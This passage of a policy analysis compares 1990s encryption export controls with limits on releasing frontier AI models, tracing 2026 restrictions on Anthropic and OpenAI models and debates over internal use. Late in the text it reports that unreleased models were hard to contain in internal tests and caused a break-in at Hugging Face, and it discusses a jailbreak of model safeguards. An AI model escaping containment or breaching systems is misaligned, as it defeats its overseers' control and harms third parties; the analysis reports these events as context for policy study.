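These totals are weak evidence about sales. Only 167 of the products, about a fifth, definitely used algorithms that the researchers classed as strong. Some of the growth also came from a more thorough search. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six when the researchers discovered a company that had existed since 1996. The earlier survey had listed 963 American products, and Hoffman and colleagues expected that number to have grown too, so demand from the growing internet probably explains part of the foreign increase. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the research.

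The German company Brokat is better evidence that the controls created a competitor. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by a government advisory committee, which found that Brokat had entered online banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so the limit on one feature had given Brokat a way into a much larger business.

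Baltimore Technologies sold a product that made up for the weak encryption in American export browsers by routing their traffic through a separate program with 128-bit encryption. Customers could keep the American browser and buy only the stronger encryption from a foreign company.

### Whether the controls worked

The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary products such as word processors. Anyone with some technical skill could download strong encryption from the internet, but businesses preferred products that an established company sold and supported. The Council also noted that encryption was not widely used in the United States either, so lack of interest partly explained its absence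 abroad. The controls did not affect major foreign powers, which made their own encryption.

Nobody could say how much business American companies had lost. The Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. It was worth several hundred million dollars a year if it included only specialised security products, and tens of billions if it included every computer product that might contain encryption. Lost sales were also hard to attribute to the controls, since a customer might have avoided an American supplier because of weak encryption or price. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, a history of these disputes, cites a 1998 projection that companies would lose $35–95bn over five years. Estimates of what a ceiling costs AI labs will probably vary as widely, particularly when they come from the labs.

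### Why the government gave way

The government relaxed the rules in stages. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit encryption if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that would let the authorities obtain users' keys. By the end of 1998, they could export encryption with keys of any length to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and strong encryption to banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in many countries.

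In September 1999, the White House announced in *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) that companies would be able to sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers abroad without a licence, after a technical review. The policy still excluded seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The change took effect in January 2000 through the U.S. Commerce Department's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies still had to report foreign sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits, so the government could monitor some sales even after giving up most of its control over them.

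Several pressures led to this decision. Researchers had repeatedly shown that export-grade encryption was easy to break, just as businesses wanted to trade over the internet. A federal judge had ruled in 1996 that source code counted as speech under the Constitution, which made it risky for the government to require a licence to publish it. CIOL reported that industry pressure was beginning to hurt the Democrats' prospects in the 2000 elections. It also quoted the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, who supported the change because his department depended on computer networks and needed strong encryption itself.

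Foreign supply was only one reason the United States relaxed its controls. As strong encryption became easier for foreigners to buy elsewhere, the controls helped American intelligence agencies less, while American companies still lost business. This weakened the case for keeping them. A deployment ceiling would come under the same pressure if foreign models exceeded it. But a government might still keep the ceiling if the main danger came from people inside the country, or if American models remained much more capable than foreign ones.

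### What an AI lab would have to move

RSA could start again abroad with two programmers and a free program, but a frontier lab would need many researchers, the weights of its models, and very large numbers of chips in working data centres. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model.

Export controls can restrict how researchers use what they know, although they cannot stop researchers from emigrating. During the encryption dispute, helping a foreign company could count as technical assistance that needed a licence. Until 1999, even foreign citizens working for American companies in the United States needed a licence to work on encryption. If the government set the same conditions for an AI lab as for RSA, the foreign branch could not use the lab's American staff or existing technology, so it would effectively be a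 new company with the lab's name.

Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, so theft is hard to prevent. But a lab with offices, customers and investors in the United States could not openly ignore a ban on exporting weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but the government turned to export controls again in June 2026.

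Data centres cannot move, and a lab that left the United States would still have to pay for the computing power it had promised to buy. It could rent capacity in its new country, but replacing all of its computing power would probably take years. It could also keep using American data centres from abroad, but much of its work would then remain subject to American law.

Getting new chips would be another obstacle to moving abroad. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the restrictions cover many chips that other countries make with American technology. A lab that moved to a close ally would have a better chance of getting chips, but allies are also the most likely to copy an American ceiling. Bellovin (1999), in *RSA's Australian deal*, pointed out that a then-recent agreement among 33 countries might lead Australia to control encryption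 exports too.

A ceiling on releases in the United States would presumably also apply to foreign models, so a lab that moved abroad would gain only the right to sell its strongest models in other countries. If the ceiling did not cover sales to foreign customers, the lab could serve them from its existing data centres without moving, much as American drug companies launched products abroad first after 1962. If it did cover those sales, the government would probably try to stop the lab from taking its technology abroad.

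An existing frontier lab therefore seems unlikely to move abroad unless it expects the ceiling to last for many years and another government offers chips, power and protection. New companies could go abroad more easily because they have less to leave behind. Individual researchers could join them, as the Elvis+ team planned to join its new European employer.

### Customers who switch to a foreign model

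Customers can move abroad much faster than laboratories can. A business that wants a stronger model than American labs are allowed to sell can buy access to a foreign one, or download it if its developer has published the weights. Chinese companies have released many of these open-weight models. They resemble the free encryption software of the 1990s, which businesses avoided because nobody reputable supported it. Lack of support is less of a barrier for AI, since a cloud company can run an open-weight model for its customers and provide the support.

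The AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that American developers were four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. A ceiling fixed at the level of today's best public model would stop American labs from releasing anything better. If the estimate describes the lead in public models, Chinese developers would match that model in four to eight months at their current pace and could then offer stronger ones. Encryption controls lasted eight years after the 1992 agreement partly because few foreign companies could offer a complete substitute, but a fixed ceiling on AI models might face serious foreign competition within its first year.

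A waiting period would hold up better. If American labs had to wait three months before each release, their public models would still be one to five months ahead of Chinese developers' models. A nine-month wait would put them one to five months behind. Both estimates assume the wait would not slow the Chinese developers.

Switching would also leave the government with less information. The National Research Council noted that officials learned a great deal about American encryption products from export reviews and much less about foreign ones. An American regulator would similarly know less about a Chinese model than about the American model it replaced.

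### Fewer American models to copy

A ceiling might also slow foreign competitors, because they could not distil a restricted American model or train on its outputs without access to it.

The AI Futures Project thinks this matters a great deal, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. It estimates that if American development stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. If the lead is four to eight months, China would then be progressing at only one-third to two-thirds of the current pace. On this view, an American limit could last longer than the present gap suggests.

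That estimate is for a halt in development, and a deployment ceiling would help less. American labs would keep discovering algorithms, some of which would reach competitors through publications and departing staff. Models below the ceiling would stay on sale, so foreign developers could still distil them. The ceiling would slow them most once they had caught up with the public American models and had nothing stronger to learn from, but by then American customers would already have a reason to switch.

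Limited external deployment could also allow some distillation, since a chosen customer could pass on a model's outputs or let someone else use its account. Distillation would still be harder than under public release, because a lab can watch a few hundred customers more closely than millions.

Foreign governments could also steal the weights, which would give them the whole model rather than an imitation. The AI Futures Project considers American labs' security far too weak to keep out a determined state. It argues that slowing development while improving security could increase the American lead, because there would be less to steal in the meantime. A deployment ceiling would not have this advantage, since the labs would keep building stronger models internally. The ceiling might also make theft more attractive, because foreign developers could no longer learn from the best American models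 by paying to use them.

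## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6

In spring and summer 2026, two American labs limited access to their most capable models. Anthropic voluntarily held back Claude Mythos Preview. The US government then forced Claude Fable 5 off the market and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The two government restrictions each lasted less than three weeks, so they are better evidence of labs' initial reactions than of how labs change their investment.

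### Anthropic's hold on Mythos

Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay that opposes delaying release unless labs also slow development and internal use. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

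Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Mythos to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. This combined a voluntary hold, which no law or regulator required, with limited external deployment. Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a weaker Claude Opus model and eventually to offer models as strong as Mythos to everyone.

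The arrangement brought in little money at first. Anthropic promised participants up to $100m of free use, which is less than 1% of its revenue in the second quarter. After that, they would pay $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. Even at that price, sales to about fifty organisations were unlikely to match those from a public release.

The public first got access to a Mythos-class model on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did, though ordinary testing would have taken some of that time. Staff used Mythos Preview to search for software flaws during the hold, but it is not publicly known how much they used it to speed up AI research. Even a detailed record of that use would not isolate the effect of the hold, because staff would have used the model anyway.

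### The executive order and the launch of Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new frontier models. It gave federal agencies until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities. The order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to a clause quoted by the Center for American Progress.

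A week later, Anthropic released a newer Mythos-class model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Because both use the same underlying model, only Fable's safeguards keep ordinary users from Mythos's hacking abilities. The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately made them oversensitive, so they also block many harmless requests.

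A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

### The export controls of 12 June

On the evening of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Under the encryption controls, Netscape had similarly offered Americans a weaker browser online because foreigners could download it too.

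#### The legal basis

The letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of export law as unprecedented. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring such remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. The military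 intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas the letter covered all foreigners.

One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the controls. The department withdrew them after 18 days, probably too soon for a court to decide whether the department had the power to impose them.

#### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Officials also cited a jailbreak found by Amazon's researchers, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, and the administration said that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within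 a few weeks. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the government was worried about a Mythos partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

These reasons imply restrictions of very different lengths. Anthropic could block one jailbreak quickly, and the government might need a few weeks to improve its defences, but the risk of foreign espionage has no obvious end. A lab could not have predicted from these reasons how long it would have to do without its best product.

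The official's account also seems to conflict with the claim that the government had approved Fable 5. Both could be true if officials asked for a pause only after learning of Amazon's findings.

#### Anthropic's reply

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the reported jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

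Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. In one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The demonstration was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5 by the standard of the American satellite rules of 2020, which place few conditions on images that foreign companies can match.

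The government may have been less worried about this demonstration than about what a better jailbreak could unlock. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had yet found one for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether a minor failure is a sign that a major one will follow.

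#### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff and the government talked almost every day. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

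On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after an absence of 19 days.

### Whether the controls reached inside Anthropic

The controls also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law treats giving technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, as it did when foreign programmers needed a licence to work on encryption. The June controls therefore also limited internal use, which an ordinary deployment ceiling would not do.

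The letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which quotes the letter, notes that the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Those remaining restrictions probably made little difference inside the company, since both versions use the same underlying model. So for 14 days, Anthropic's foreign staff needed a licence to use its best model.

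American staff were free to use it throughout. Anthropic said it had suspended access for "all users" but did not say whether that included these employees. An employer knows its workers' nationalities, so Anthropic did not need to cut off its American employees as it had cut off its American customers.

The loss to Anthropic's research was probably small. If half its researchers were foreign nationals, over the 14 days the lab would have lost the equivalent of one week's use of Mythos 5 by its whole research staff. Foreign researchers could still use older models, because the order covered only the two new ones. *Beware delaying public deployment* likewise concludes that the controls may have delayed internal use but did not delay development.

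The order could have done much more damage if it had lasted longer. Mayer Brown warns that the letter, read broadly, might also require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain a lab's AI systems. A lab with many foreign researchers would then struggle to build its next model.

The government restored internal use and access for selected institutions before it restored public access. From 26 to 30 June, only Anthropic's staff and approved organisations could use the model, so the controls worked much like an ordinary deployment ceiling.

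### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. It had planned to release the model to everyone. At the government's request, it instead began with about 20 government-approved companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

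Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that agreeing to the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. In public he called the limited launch "bad news". OpenAI said it did not want to release models this way in future.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. A White House official denied this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

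The request concerned customers, so OpenAI could still use the model for its own research. The commercial cost depends on how long the model would have stayed ahead. If competitors would have overtaken it after three months, 13 days is about a seventh of its lead. Fable 5 was also unavailable for the first five days of the preview, which reduced OpenAI's disadvantage.

### The unpublished framework

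In early August, the administration reportedly finished the last task in the June order, a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models". It did not publish the text. The Center for American Progress describes these as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If the framework uses a similar definition, its threshold will rise as models improve. The public would then wait for each new model to pass review instead of being held to a fixed level of capability.

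How far the public would lag behind depends on how long a review takes. Outsiders cannot look up how long that is, what a model must do to pass, or what happens to a lab that declines to take part. Labs that already work with the government presumably know more than their customers or new competitors do.

The table compares the restrictions.

| Restriction | Who imposed it | Authority | Who had access | Length |
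|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own decision | Anthropic's staff and more than 50 organisations | 9 weeks from the announcement to the release of Fable 5 |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Export law, in a disputed new use | No customers at first; more than 100 American institutions from 26 June, for Mythos 5 only | 18 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | None; officially voluntary | OpenAI's staff and about 20 approved companies at first | 13 days |
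| August framework | Trump administration | Executive order of 2 June; officially voluntary | Not public | Not public |

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. In its view, the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It accepts that no single step created this system. But it argues that after the government removed Anthropic's models from the market, other labs could not treat the next request as truly optional. Two weeks after the removal, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6.

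The White House responds that the June order rules out mandatory licensing and that testing is voluntary. Whether this is convincing depends on what happens to a lab that refuses, and only Anthropic is known to have done so. The official who spoke to Axios said that the government imposed the export controls after Anthropic would not pause its release, which is good evidence that refusing had serious consequences.

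From 12 to 30 June, Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreigners. The letter of 26 June let Lutnick change the list of approved organisations at any time. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

The restrictions look less like licensing in OpenAI's case. The government did not publicly threaten the company, which had expected it might have to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. The model also reached the public in under two weeks, much faster than a drug gets through FDA review. But a voluntary system would look the same as a licensing system as long as every lab agreed to every request, so it would take another refusal to tell them apart.

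The think tank also fears political abuse. It suggests that a president could give one party early access to a model before an election, hold back a competitor of a company in which his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's outputs. It does not claim that any of this has happened. The administration's earlier dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude makes such abuse more plausible, since Judge Lin later found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech.

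The think tank and Anthropic both accept the government having some power to stop a release. The think tank wants Congress to grant a temporary power, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Anthropic asked for a transparent legal process based on technical evidence. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to discover.

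Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could also make the rules clearer by identifying the technical features that worry it and publishing a control based on them. Labs could then plan around a known threshold instead of waiting for a letter.

### Sales and fundraising

Sales of older models continued to grow while Anthropic withheld its best one. Before the controls, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company expected revenue of $10.9bn in the second quarter, up from $4.8bn in the first. Actual revenue exceeded $11.5bn (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*), even though Fable 5 was unavailable for the last fifth of the quarter.

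The suspension may still have cost Anthropic money, since the forecast may have been cautious and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned with Fable 5 on sale. But two facts suggest that the immediate loss was small. The order left every older Claude model available, including those behind Anthropic's fast-growing programming product, Claude Code, so business customers who paid by use could switch to an older model. Fable 5 was also free for subscribers until 22 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, so Anthropic lost only about a week of their extra payments before the quarter ended.

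Fable's safeguards may have cost Anthropic more than the model's suspension did. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. When the export controls began, it acknowledged that this requirement had "real costs" with customers. Mowshowitz lists the data rule among the company's problems in the third quarter, when growth slowed sharply. Anthropic had adopted the rule before the export controls, so these costs came from releasing a dangerous model to the public, not from the government's order.

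The voluntary hold did not deter investors. In May, while Mythos was still unavailable to the public, Anthropic raised $65bn at a valuation of $965bn, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. OpenAI had been valued at $852bn in March. Investors may have taken the hold as a sign of how capable the model was, and they knew that Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

The export controls were different because Anthropic could not end them. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts from before and after the order. Its central forecast for Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing stayed near $1.1tn. But the low end of its range fell from $750bn to $627bn, and its estimated chance that Anthropic would list its shares by late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. After the controls ended, the low end recovered to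 about $720bn.

These are one forecaster's estimates, not market prices. They fit the theory that an unpredictable rule does much of its harm by adding uncertainty, even if the most likely outcome stays the same. Anthropic priced its share offering on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast FutureSearch made during the suspension.

### Computing power and the next models

Anthropic made some of its largest commitments to buy computing power while it was withholding Mythos. In April, it promised to spend more than $100bn with Amazon over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The same month, it arranged a large supply of Google's chips from 2027 to 2031. A contract with SpaceX that became public in May costs Anthropic $1.25bn a month until May 2029.

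Anthropic would probably not have signed these contracts if it had expected the hold to ruin its sales. But large contracts take time to negotiate, so it may have planned them before it decided to limit Mythos. The SpaceX contract also lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75bn of the $45bn, and it can give up the capacity if its prospects worsen.

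By October, Anthropic's commitments had reached roughly $800bn, according to Mowshowitz's summary of its prospectus. Not all of the increase came after June, because the earlier announcements did not cover every contract. Still, there is no sign that the export controls made the company stop buying.

Anthropic also kept releasing new models. By 6 October, less than four months after launching Fable 5, it was offering Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The controls therefore did not stop development, but it is unclear whether they slowed it, because work on some of these models had probably begun before June. In September, OpenAI decided to delay training its most powerful models, but this followed a security incident rather than a limit on releases.

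There is no good comparison group for measuring the effects of the restrictions. Google DeepMind comes closest, since it competes at the frontier and was not a target of the June restrictions, but Google can pay for AI research from its other businesses and could see that its own models might be next. A difference between Google and Anthropic could therefore have other causes, and a similarity would not prove that the restrictions had no effect. Demand was also growing so fast in 2026 that it could easily have hidden a modest loss. The restrictions were too brief to show what labs would do if they expected to be kept out of the public market for years.

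### Safeguards and access for the government

The clearest change was in safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving staff from other teams. It did this during its voluntary hold, before the government intervened. Anthropic could not sell a Mythos-class model to the public until it had safeguards it trusted, which gave it a commercial reason to do safety work. Some of the staff may have come from capability work, but Anthropic did not say which teams they left.

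The export controls added to this effort. Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic started a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Most of this work protects against misuse by customers. It does little to make a model safer inside the lab, where staff may use it without the same classifiers.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a "significant" but unspecified share of computing power for joint testing and research. These commitments make the government more of an inspector than a customer and would not replace lost public sales.

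The Department of Defense said in mid-June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). It was responding to the dispute over military uses, not to the export controls. Less than two weeks later, other government agencies were among the institutions that regained access to Mythos 5, before the public regained access to Fable 5.

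Foreign users had less influence over who got access first. European officials complained to Semafor about depending on decisions made in Washington. Foreign users could not get around the controls by using a data centre in their own country, because the controls applied to every foreign national wherever the model ran.

Limited access began as a temporary hold on one model, but it outlasted the summer and became a regular way of selling to selected customers. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing with a broader programme that has three levels of access for security professionals. Applicants who qualify get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocked requests.

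## Anthropic's November 2026 release pause and the proposals to limit internal use

In November 2026, Anthropic again held back new models, and this time also limited how its own staff build and use them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposes laws to limit internal use at every frontier lab.

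### What Anthropic announced

When the essay appeared, Anthropic had already paused the general release of new frontier models to improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. Some launches slipped as a result, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The pause is voluntary and has no end date. Older models stay on sale, and Anthropic itself decides when the classifiers are good enough.

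Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. It wants time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow.

Two other measures limit internal use. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes a model more capable than any before it, researchers may not use it to develop stronger successors. Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

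Anthropic is also moving staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved from model-building teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. This directly reduces capability work. But it is poor evidence that a deployment ceiling slows research by cutting a lab's expected income, because Anthropic chose the release pause and the slowdown together and gave safety as the reason for both.

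Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks, so the price may have moved for other reasons, but investors do not seem to have expected the pause to cost the company much.

### How far the delays slow progress

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead.

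*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week pause would delay dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5–7% of its length, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run, not its research. In a footnote quoted by Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that smaller-scale research would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

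Both could be right, because the next model may arrive more than a month late while the research behind later models hardly slows, particularly if researchers use the idle chips for experiments. But Lifland's figure comes from a forecasting model that nobody can yet check against events. His group also wants a full pause in AI research, so a low estimate supports its case for stronger measures.

Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait if Anthropic keeps it up while AI takes over AI research. He estimates that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a delay of up to 84 days, based on six model generations with a 14-day wait each, and considers even that hopelessly short. His calculation assumes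 no progress during the waits, but researchers would keep working with the previous model, so Lifland's lower estimate is more plausible.

### The debate about keeping models internal

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to release their strongest models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe those models can be released safely. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want the labs to stop training new ones.

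The public has already seen some of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but not from the model itself. According to Mills, unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and they were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

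One suggestion is that labs keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them, for example in science and mathematics. Labs would then earn money from models they never released, which would weaken a ceiling's effect on investment.

Axios's sources were anonymous, and employees who want slower development have a reason to talk to reporters. But their account is consistent with OpenAI's reply that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

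### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automating AI research involves both engineering, such as writing code and running experiments, and research, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Models are much better at the engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

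The size of the speed-up depends heavily on what one measures. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software, and that its engineers produced about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports lower estimates from Anthropic's researchers, who thought Claude Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity and Mythos Preview had quadrupled it. He doubts these figures because an earlier study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

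In the newest measurement of how fast the models themselves are improving, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, up to late October 2026, and interviewed staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and concluded that AI probably caused most of the increase. Eight times as much code has accompanied only about twice as much progress, presumably because researchers also need computing power, results and good ideas.

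The measurement has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the estimate applies to "well specified tasks". The estimate also covers only one company.

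Models still do badly at some work that needs judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published later in November, reports METR's tests of public models. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results may not apply to the stronger models inside labs. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models.

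Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met it. According to Constantin, Anthropic agreed by the end of November.

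### What internal use is worth to a lab

One way to value internal use is by the extra computing power a lab would need to do research equally fast without AI's help. If the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, a lab whose models make it 1.5 times as fast would need 1.5² = 2.25 times as much research compute to keep that pace without them.

Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of this went to research, roughly the share Downing estimated for the first half of the year, its research compute cost about $6.7bn. The table applies the calculation to METR's range, assuming that AI caused half of the acceleration, which is slightly less than METR thinks likely.

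| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress compared with the earlier period | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times |
| Pace with AI's contribution alone | 1.15 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Research compute needed without AI | 1.32 times | 2.25 times | 4 times |
| Extra cost per quarter | $2bn | $8bn | $20bn |

For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $13.7bn more than the cost of the compute that served its customers. Under the central estimate, customers would account for about 62% of the value Anthropic gets from its models, and internal use for about 38%. This is close to the 60% share from public sales in the earlier calculation of how a ceiling would affect research.

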